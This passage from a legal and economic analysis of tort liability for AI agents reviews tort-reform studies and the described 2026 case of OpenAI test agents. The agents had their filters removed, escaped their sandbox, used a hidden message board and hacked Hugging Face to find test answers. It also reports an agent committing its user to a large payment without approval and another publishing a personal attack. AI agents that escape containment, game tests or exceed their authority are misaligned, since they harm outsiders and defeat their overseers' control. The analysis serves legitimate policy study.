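Complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which supports this explanation. But the babies' scores on the standard health check at birth did not change either, and the effect of caps on complications became uncertain when the researchers left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between poor birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or tort reforms. They suggest that fear of lawsuits may lead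 obstetricians to take more precautions than are worthwhile. But Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, looked at hospitals more generally and found more preventable injuries to patients after states capped damages.

On balance, the evidence suggests that malpractice liability has a modest deterrent effect, even though insurance pays most doctors' damages. Currie and MacLeod think that doctors worry more about their reputation and the time a lawsuit takes than about damages. Their result on joint liability is relevant to AI because an accident may involve a developer, a deployer and the supplier of a tool that the AI agent used. A rule that ties a developer's payments to its own mistakes should make it take more care, but it leaves victims undercompensated when the company mostly at fault cannot pay.

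Malpractice caps also affected the companies that sell to doctors. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared states between 1985 and 2005 and found that caps on pain-and-suffering damages reduced medical device patents by about 14%. In their model, a doctor values a device at

b − rH

where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the risk of a bad outcome, and H is what the doctor expects a bad outcome to cost in malpractice claims. When H is high, doctors will pay for a device that lowers r, such as a better monitor, even if it offers patients little other benefit. A cap lowers H and shrinks the market for such devices. It also makes doctors more willing to try risky devices with large benefits, so patenting could have moved either way.

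Medical device patents fell most in fields where patients sue most often, such as surgery and orthopaedics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in innovation in those states is an unlikely cause. The most valuable patents, judged by later citations, were also unaffected. Manufacturers' own liability changed little, because federal law already blocked state-law claims over many devices. This helps reconcile the result with Galasso and Luo's other finding, that lawsuits drove suppliers out of the implant business. Suppliers that face liability may leave a market, but when their customers face it, demand for safer products can rise. Galasso and Luo did not test whether having fewer new devices harmed patients.

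The same could happen with AI. A bank that has to pay when its AI agent harms outsiders has a reason to pay more for a safer model, which gives the developer a return on its safety spending. A law that shielded only deployers from liability could therefore also weaken developers' incentive to invest in safety.

### Accidental deaths across whole states

The most favourable estimate of tort reform's effect on safety comes from Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). They compared non-road accidental deaths across US states from 1981 to 2000 and estimated that the period's reforms together were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They argue that many defendants sell things that make people safer. If lawsuits raise the price of medicines, safety equipment or emergency care, people buy less of them, and some suppliers and doctors leave the market. Potential victims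 may also take more care when they expect less compensation.

Another possible explanation is that deaths were already falling faster in the states that passed reforms. When Rubin and Shepherd checked this by allowing each state its own long-term trend, most of their results disappeared.

| Reform | Estimated change in deaths | Change after allowing for each state's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on pain-and-suffering damages | −3.5% | −2.2% (weakly significant) |
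| Stricter proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% (not significant) |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% (not significant) |
| Limits on interest added before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Subtracting the victim's insurance payments from damages | +4.7% | +3.6% (significant) |
| Telling juries about those insurance payments | +2.4% | −1.2% (not significant) |

The estimated effect of limiting product liability, the reform closest to the AI case, fell to almost nothing. The result that held up best was that deaths increased when courts subtracted the victim's own insurance payments from damages. Deterrence theory predicts this increase, because the reform can leave the injurer paying nothing.

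There are other reasons to doubt the total of 24,000. About half of the deaths were falls, poisonings and drownings, and in many of these cases there was probably no one to sue. Manufacturers also design products for a national market, so a change in one state's law gives them little reason to redesign. Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, estimated that the reforms of 1980 to 2000 had led to about 7,500 more road deaths. A fall in deaths after a reform can also be a sign that deterrence works. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths declined after states reformed joint liability, and they think this was because potential injurers took more care.

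### Vaccines and a fund for the injured

When Congress cut liability for childhood vaccines, it created a substitute. In the early 1980s, parents sued the manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine over brain damage they believed it had caused. Prices rose steeply and several manufacturers left the market. In late 1984, federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses because supplies were short.

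The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a compensation fund, now financed by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, but they don't have to prove fault. If the injury is on an official list and appears within a set time after vaccination, they also don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Families can reject the fund's decision and go to court, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

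The supply of whooping cough vaccine recovered, although several childhood vaccines ran short again in 2001 and 2002 after production problems and another manufacturer's exit. Rubin and Shepherd cite research by Manning, which found that lower liability costs make vaccines cheaper. The tax offset some of that saving. Galasso and Luo cite a study by Finkelstein, which found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose 2.5-fold in response to three policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines. The 1986 Act was only one of the three, so the whole increase can't be attributed to it.

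Vaccine makers still faced safety regulation after Congress cut their liability. The FDA still had to approve each vaccine, and the Act required doctors and manufacturers to report certain injuries. A national database has collected these reports since 1990. In 1999, the reports showed that some infants had suffered bowel obstructions after receiving a new rotavirus vaccine, and officials suspended its use less than a year after approval. A whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects replaced the old one during the 1990s, but Japan had used that type since 1981, so the Act had little to do with the change. Because the law changed for the whole country at once, there is no comparison group to show whether vaccines would have been even safer with liability in place.

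### What carries over to agents that harm strangers

Pilots could respond to GARA because they knew the risks of their own planes and decided when to fly. Strangers harmed by an AI agent have much less control. Someone can use a stronger password and a hospital can back up its records, but neither knows which agent will attack or can choose a safer one. Most would also struggle to identify and sue the developer, so they already bear most of the loss. In the model of shared care, cutting liability helps by making potential victims more careful, but taking away these strangers' right to sue would give them little extra reason to be careful and would still reduce the developer's incentive to spend on safety.

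For victims who are strangers to the AI developer, the studies of road deaths and hospital injuries are a better guide than the study of pilots. They suggest that harm rises somewhat when liability falls, though the road studies conflict and patients are not strangers to their hospital. The effect could be much larger or smaller for a developer, because drivers and doctors are individuals with their own lives or careers at stake.

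The pilots' case applies better to deployers. A company that lets an agent run its payroll can restrict the agent's permissions and have someone check its payments, and it will do more of this if it bears its own losses. Lawmakers could therefore reduce what a deployer can recover from a developer without limiting outsiders' claims. The comparison fails for old agents that run on a developer's own servers. The developer can still retrain, restrict or withdraw them, so liability gives it a reason to do so. A model that anyone can download is more like an old plane, because the developer can't change the copies already in use.

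The effect on safety also depends on how liability is cut. A cap, like the one that protects nuclear operators, doesn't change awards below it, so it weakens the incentive most for the largest accidents. A compensation fund financed by a flat tax pays victims, but the tax gives manufacturers no reason to improve because careful and careless ones pay the same amount. Regulators approved aircraft and vaccines before sale and investigated accidents or collected reports of them afterwards. If a legislature gave AI developers the same protection from lawsuits without that supervision, it would remove the main legal check on how they treat people who never chose to use their agents.

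## Who answers for what an AI agent does

A court can't order an AI agent to pay damages, because an agent is not a legal person and owns nothing. Its victims have to sue a company or an individual and show a legal reason why that defendant should pay. That reason is easy to find if someone told the agent to do the harmful thing, but harder to find if nobody ordered or expected it, as will often be the case when an agent chooses how to reach a goal.

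American lawyers have four main ways to hold a company liable for harm caused by an AI agent. They can show that the company was careless, treat the agent as its employee, treat the agent as a defective product, or argue that running the agent was so dangerous that the company should pay however careful it was. An incident in July 2026 is a hard test for all four, because the agents involved were still inside the laboratory that had trained them.

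### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off some of the filters that normally stop them so it could measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they exploited security flaws to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

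Most of the intrusion took place between 10 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion came from its own agents. A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release played the main part, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller one.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI said that the agents had used four accounts on other services and that its own customers' data was not affected.

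On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which revealed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team had seen agents getting online without permission and using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and restarted the tests, and the break-in began within days.

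The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the decisions in May, June and early July that would matter most in a negligence case. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

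### Careless training, testing and supervision

A plaintiff can bring a negligence claim even if nobody ordered the intrusion, by pointing to human conduct such as how people trained the agent, set up the test and reacted to warnings. The law firm HSF Kramer, writing two days after OpenAI's disclosure, thought that courts could handle such claims with the familiar principles of duty, breach and causation. Negligence also applies whether or not the company has sold anything. Ramakrishnan considers this one of its main advantages, because negligence can then cover internal tests, stolen models and models given away for free.

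Courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the argument that misbehaviour by agents is foreseeable as a class even when a particular act is not, and accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents getting online, which weakens any claim that the break-in at Hugging Face was a complete surprise. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) predicts that the next developer will find it even harder to plead ignorance.

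A plaintiff could accuse OpenAI of carelessness at several points:

- **Training.** OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings and getting results by unintended methods. It said that this may have contributed to the incident. A plaintiff would have to prove that better training would have prevented the break-in, which is difficult even for experts.
- **Test design.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves came from that group. Giving persistent agents tasks that may be impossible, with no way to give up, looks like a mistake, but it may not have looked like one beforehand.
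- **Supervision.** If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June, or had not restarted them after 5 July, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face when they did. The precaution would have cost a delay to some research.

The supervision claim seems the strongest because the precaution and the harm are so directly linked. OpenAI's best reply is that the warnings look clearer in hindsight. OpenAI also says that the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. A jury might hold their ignorance against the company, since another team had seen the agents using the board weeks earlier.

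The biggest obstacle is the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered. It had to spend staff time on the incident, which exposed its private data and passwords. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public. Negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. An older tort, interference with someone's property, may not help either. In 2003, California's highest court held that Intel could not use this tort against a former employee who sent mass emails, because the messages had not damaged its computers or impaired their operation. Hugging Face has a better argument than Intel had, because the agents took over a server, but copying data doesn't fit the tort well.

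Ramakrishnan calls this type of gap a "remedial black hole". He proposes that courts extend developers' duty of care to cover acts by an agent that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. If an agent broke into a computer system, for example, a court could use the federal anti-hacking statute to define the wrong. The developer would still be liable only if it had been careless. He acknowledges that the duty would be new.

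### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

Even when the law recognises the loss, proving carelessness can cost more than the case is worth. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned should be able to put the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then infer that the developer was careless, but it wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

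Courts already allow similar inferences. A jury may infer that a defendant was careless if the accident is the kind that carelessness usually causes, and many states accept a product's obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

The malfunction rule could have a large effect on whether victims sue. Suppose a victim has lost $500,000, and a suit that relies on experts would cost $250,000 in total and have a 40% chance of winning. The expected award is $200,000, less than the cost, so the victim doesn't sue. If the rule lets the victim sue without experts for $50,000, the suit is worth bringing even if the chance of winning falls to 30%, because the expected award is $150,000. The developer's expected liability rises from zero to $150,000, so the developer gains more from preventing the accident.

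Experts may also be hard to find at any price. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists used to work for AI developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. He cites METR as an example of an organisation that employs former staff of such companies.

Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, behaviour that violates clear safety expectations, or behaviour that the developer specifically intended to prevent. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to meet all of them, but OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had removed the filters that would have stopped them. An agent that breaks into a practice target is working correctly, so the malfunction was leaving the test and attacking a real company. A court would have to compare what the agent did with its assignment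 as well as with the criminal law.

The malfunction rule would add little to a suit by Hugging Face, because OpenAI has published much of the evidence a plaintiff would need. It would help more if an agent emptied a small firm's bank account and the developer disclosed nothing about it. In either case, the plaintiff would still have to establish a duty, causation and a loss that the law recognises. Ramakrishnan's two proposals belong together because the rule wouldn't help a victim to whom the developer owed no duty.

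Juries may also find carelessness where there was none, since even careful developers will have malfunctions and a shocking one may sway the jury. The stronger version could come close to strict liability in practice if developers can rarely prove that they took enough care. The milder version seems a better starting point, since developers with good records of their precautions could still win.

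### The agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful and had forbidden the conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a tort, and acted within the scope of the job. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, victims would not have to find a careless engineer or prove what a manager knew. HSF Kramer describes this idea as untested.

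The limit on scope would cause less trouble than expected. A delivery driver who speeds to meet a deadline is still doing the job, but the employer usually isn't liable if the driver takes the van to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic. OpenAI's agents were mostly like the speeding driver, because they attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test OpenAI had set. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were helping other agents, which is closer to a frolic.

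The main difficulty is that a company answers for an employee's act only if the employee committed a tort. Whether an employee did so depends on what they intended or how a reasonable person would have behaved. An agent can't legally commit a tort, so there is nothing for the company to answer for. For deliberate acts, a court could perhaps look at the agent's recorded reasoning. For accidents, it would need a standard of care, and it is unclear whether that should be a competent human, a typical agent or the best agent available. An agent that drives better than people but worse than its competitors would meet the human standard but not that of the best agent. Ramakrishnan thinks many courts would reasonably hesitate to change the law this much.

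An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes going further than vicarious liability. It would treat everything an AI does as the act of whoever is running it, and where the law requires intent, a court would look for it in the AI. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. But if Google ran Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own computers, Google would be responsible and Kimi's developer would pay nothing, even if the way it trained the model had caused the behaviour.

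### Defective products and dangerous activities

To win a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Victims can sue even if they weren't customers. It is not settled whether an AI model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court had clearly decided by 2026 whether software is a product or a service.

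A product liability claim over internal testing is difficult even if a model is a product, because the developer has not sold or distributed it. A developer that caused harm through a careless test would escape product liability as long as the model was still in the laboratory. Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability directs a jury's attention to the finished product and the interests of consumers. At OpenAI, the clearest failure was in a procedure, and the victims were outsiders.

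Strict liability for dangerous activities doesn't require a sale. The activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk of serious harm even when people take reasonable care, and the injury must result from the danger that makes the activity unusual. Running hundreds of hacking agents with their safeguards reduced is a better candidate than AI development in general, because few companies do it and the danger is obvious.

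This claim would probably still fail for the Hugging Face intrusion. Courts developed the rule for physical dangers, and nobody suffered physical harm. OpenAI also responded with stricter isolation, better monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which suggests that reasonable care might have prevented the break-in. A plaintiff could answer that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, so even well-funded developers can't contain their agents, but all three companies may have been careless.

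### The suit under California's computer crime law

Hugging Face had not sued OpenAI by the end of September 2026, but a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), did so in its place on 29 September, in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

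LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing others to do so, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". It says about 700 agents took part and cites METR's finding that some agents, in their reasoning, described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical".

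Section 502 lets the owner of a computer sue for damages, but LASST doesn't own the computers, so it is using California's Unfair Competition Law. Under that law, private plaintiffs can ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice if they have lost money or property because of it. LASST says its staff had to spend dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident instead of doing other work. In a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, California's highest court ruled in 2023 that diverted staff time is a sufficient loss, provided that the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself. LASST may find it hard to separate those hours from work on the lawsuit, because its business is litigation.

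LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which lawmakers passed as AB 316 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without it, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' own choices broke the causal link between its conduct and the break-in.

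The section removes a defence, but the plaintiff must still prove every part of the case. Yao describes the section as barring autonomy only as a standalone defence. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, what it could have foreseen and the fault of others. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove a duty, a lack of reasonable care, causation and a loss that the law recognises. In a product case, the plaintiff must prove a defect. OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted on their own, but because LASST must prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", the company can argue that nobody there knew.

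LASST replies that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Some staff knew by late May that agents were getting online, but OpenAI says it didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face hack until 20 July. Wilful blindness usually means deliberately avoiding the truth, which is worse than carelessness, and the repairs in early July suggest that OpenAI thought it had dealt with the problem. LASST could instead ask the court to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company, but that would be much like vicarious liability, which section 1714.46 doesn't provide for. HSF Kramer sees a similar difficulty in Britain's computer misuse law, which also depends on what a person knew and intended.

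LASST is asking for an injunction and its legal fees rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would make developers change how they build AI. A company that disobeys an injunction can face fines, so the order could give OpenAI a financial reason to take more care. But if it covers only what OpenAI does "knowingly", the same argument about knowledge would arise again after the next escape.

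OpenAI called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". In early October the case was still at the complaint stage, with no ruling on the claims. On 12 November, four other nonprofits filed a much broader suit under the Unfair Competition Law. It asks the court to freeze development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. No court had ruled on it by the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). State attorneys general have also taken action, and lawmakers have proposed bills in response to the incident.

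Whitmer called Hugging Face the obvious plaintiff and said there were "structural reasons" why it had not acted. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had instead asked OpenAI for a public record of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI can refuse such a request without going to court. If companies that work with AI developers would rather negotiate than sue, developers' expected liability will stay low even for intrusions as well documented as this one.

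### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It could try to blame Hugging Face's security for part of the loss, but nobody else had trained the agents or given them their task. Most commercial agents involve more parties. Section 1714.46 stops each party from using the agent's autonomy as a defense, but each can still try to blame the others.

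Yao suggests identifying where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the user controls every step, the agent is a tool, and the user answers for the result unless the tool was defective. If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the relationship is more like hiring a contractor, and responsibility depends on who controlled the methods. If the agent goes beyond anything the user authorised, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic and turns to strict product liability. Because the agent, unlike an employee, can't be sued personally, the claim passes to the developer.

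Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to make a large financial commitment. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the agent presented that commitment to him for approval. A developer that built an agent able to commit its user to such a sum without the user's approval bears much of the fault. A deployer that had turned off a confirmation step would be more to blame.

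Users can also take on responsibility by giving an agent too much freedom. In February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator hadn't asked for the attack, but had reportedly chosen to let the agent publish blog posts with few instructions and no review.

Yao would use logs of the agent's actions to settle such disputes, and would require developers to build agents that keep these logs and check their limits before acting. This should work best for disputes between a user and a developer, who can both see at least part of the record. A stranger whose accounts an agent has emptied will usually have no logs. The division of fault matters to that victim mainly if one of the companies can't pay.

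Companies can also divide the cost by contract. HSF Kramer advises that businesses using agents check who pays if an agent exceeds its limits and harms someone else. The victim can still sue the developer, but the contract can require the deployer to reimburse whatever the developer has to pay. A large developer may be able to insist on this term. The deployer then has a reason to restrict the agent's permissions or look for a safer supplier, but it can't retrain the model, and the developer has less reason to.

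## How US law turns AI harm into a cost for developers

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system sue mainly under state law. The first big test is usually a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. Plaintiffs who get past this stage can demand the company's documents and question its staff, but they may still lose at trial. The main AI rulings so far come from this stage, so none establishes that a developer was liable. Most of these rulings concern chatbots rather than agents.

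The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the developer with computing services. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to George Mason University (2026), the court refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately. The case later settled, so no higher court has reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning.

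### Product or service

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Courts also don't usually treat words and ideas as products, so a reader can't bring this kind of claim over the contents of a book. Conway let Garcia sue over the app's design, including its lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. Conway cited a Florida trial court that had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a suit by someone who was hit by a driver and alleged that the app had distracted the driver.

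An agent that deletes files or shuts down equipment isn't expressing an idea, so this distinction may help its victims more than it helps a chatbot's users. It is less clear whether a model's trained behaviour counts as part of its design. Engineers decide whether an app checks ages, but what a model does also depends on the request and the situation. Google made a similar argument in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide on the grounds that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

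Sharkey would abandon the formal distinction between products and services and allow a product claim whenever a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That would probably cover advanced agents. But judges would then have to decide how dangerous a model is before hearing the evidence about its dangers. If a court decides that a model is a service, people harmed by it can still sue for negligence.

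### Two tests for a defective design

A design is defective under the consumer-expectation test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the risk-utility test if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Sharkey says that most courts use some form of the risk-utility test, and that some require the plaintiff to describe a reasonable alternative design. Plaintiffs in California can use either test. If they use risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

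*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on the consumer expectations test. This test suits flagrant misconduct, since nobody expects a travel agent's software to break into an airline's computers. It is less useful for subtle mistakes, because most people have little idea how often to expect an AI agent to misread an invoice. California courts reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. People who never used the product can also sue, at least in Florida, whose highest court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

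To see how the risk-utility test applies to an AI agent, suppose one controls the ventilation in 10,000 apartment buildings. To save energy, it sometimes turns off fans that remove carbon monoxide. This injures five tenants a year, each with losses of $2 million. A tenant's lawyer could propose that a building manager approve some of the agent's actions. Assume each approval costs $5 of the manager's time and the software costs $500,000 a year.

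| Alternative design | Approvals per building each year | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented each year | Harm prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves any action that turns off safety equipment | 20 | $1.5 million | 4 | $8 million |
| Manager approves every action | 2,000 | $100.5 million | 4.5 | $9 million |

A jury could find the original design defective because the first alternative design costs much less than the harm it would prevent. The second alternative costs far too much to support that finding. The tenant must also show that the first alternative would have prevented this injury, and could lose if the manager approved every request without reading it.

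The lawyer could instead argue that the developer should have trained the model never to turn off those fans. That might be cheaper and better, but an expert would have to show that the training would have worked without making the agent worse at its job. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) lists a feasible alternative design among the requirements that still limit claims. The risk-utility test may therefore encourage approval steps and limited permissions, which a jury can easily understand, more than it encourages research into more reliable models.

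### When a user or another company acts in between

A developer sued for negligence can argue that it had no duty to prevent what someone else chose to do. Under Florida law, a company usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless the person is in its custody, and Conway agreed that Character Technologies did not have custody of Sewell. But she found that the company had a duty because Florida law also requires care from anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable general risk to others and who can control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google's employees had warned about the technology.

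Other cases involve victims who may never have used the chatbot. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Another suit was brought by the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling dealt with the suit's overlap with state court cases and didn't resolve whether OpenAI had a duty.

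A specific warning makes harm much easier to foresee. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it heard of the situation, while her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months.

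If an agent takes a harmful step on its own, the developer can't blame an intervening human decision, and in California section 1714.46 also prevents it from blaming the agent's autonomy. The developer can blame a criminal who tells the agent to attack someone, but this defense may fail if misuse was the very risk the developer should have guarded against. A developer that publishes tests of how well its model can hack will struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

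A deployer may also have connected a sound model to something dangerous. Sharkey compares this to a Supreme Court case in which a turbine manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company added. By analogy, a developer that learns that customers routinely give its agent unlimited access to payments may have to warn them, even after the sale. A warning claim fails if the person who should have been warned already knew of the danger or would have ignored the warning. Strangers don't see an agent's warnings, so they would probably have to show that a warning would have changed what the deployer did.

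### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If one Facebook user defames another, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that a chatbot is the speaker of its own answers. But a chatbot also draws on text that other people wrote, so whether Section 230 protects its developer is still open to dispute.

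A federal judge in California considered the issue in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, say the decision may mean that section 230 does not protect advertising content produced by a platform's own AI tools. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the judge was only ruling on a motion to dismiss and that the decision does not bind other courts. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that many chatbot suits avoid the issue by relying on theories that do not depend on section 230. The section 230 defence looks weaker still when an AI agent breaks into a computer, because the victim isn't complaining about published information.

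Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, as it protects players' right to the content of video games. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and says that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims over other media for decades. The objection has some force for chatbots, because people read their output much as they read a book, but much less for an agent that transfers money or disables equipment.

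### Disclaimers and purely financial loss

Developers' terms of service often limit the damages customers can claim. Courts generally enforce such limits between businesses, at least for financial losses, but are much more reluctant to enforce them when a consumer has suffered a physical injury. Children can cancel many contracts, and Garcia cancelled any her son had made with Character Technologies. The terms don't limit claims by people who never agreed to them.

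The rule on financial loss is a bigger obstacle for strangers. In general, nobody has to pay for carelessness that costs a stranger money without injuring them or damaging their property. In 2019 California's highest court applied this rule to a gas leak near Los Angeles that had driven thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses could not recover the income they lost when customers left by suing for negligence. Courts worry that one accident could otherwise lead to almost endless claims. In product cases, a buyer whose only loss is the product itself or lost profits usually has to rely on the contract.

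The rule has exceptions for fraud and some special relationships, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Still, it excludes much of the harm that agents seem most likely to do. If an agent's mistakes took shops' payment systems offline and cost strangers $10 million a year in lost sales, the harm would be as large as in the ventilation example, but the developer might pay nothing in negligence. The wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes would probably not cover innocent mistakes like these.

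### Why American lawsuits can be so expensive

A developer that can't get a case dismissed faces large costs even if it expects to win. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its witnesses, which can uncover warnings that managers ignored. Judges may allow discovery even on an odd theory. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation and claimed that it had deliberately built bias against him into its model. He said he had learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge called the theory sensational but refused in July 2026 to reject it without any discovery.

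Plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of the award paid only if they win. In US courts each side normally pays its own legal costs, so a losing plaintiff doesn't have to reimburse the company. Suppose a family has a 30% chance of winning $5 million and the lawyer would receive 40%. The expected fee is $600,000, so the case is worth taking if it costs $250,000 to prepare. A shop owner who has lost $60,000 would have trouble finding a lawyer, because even a certain win would bring a fee of only $24,000. This may be one reason the current suits are mostly about deaths and serious injuries.

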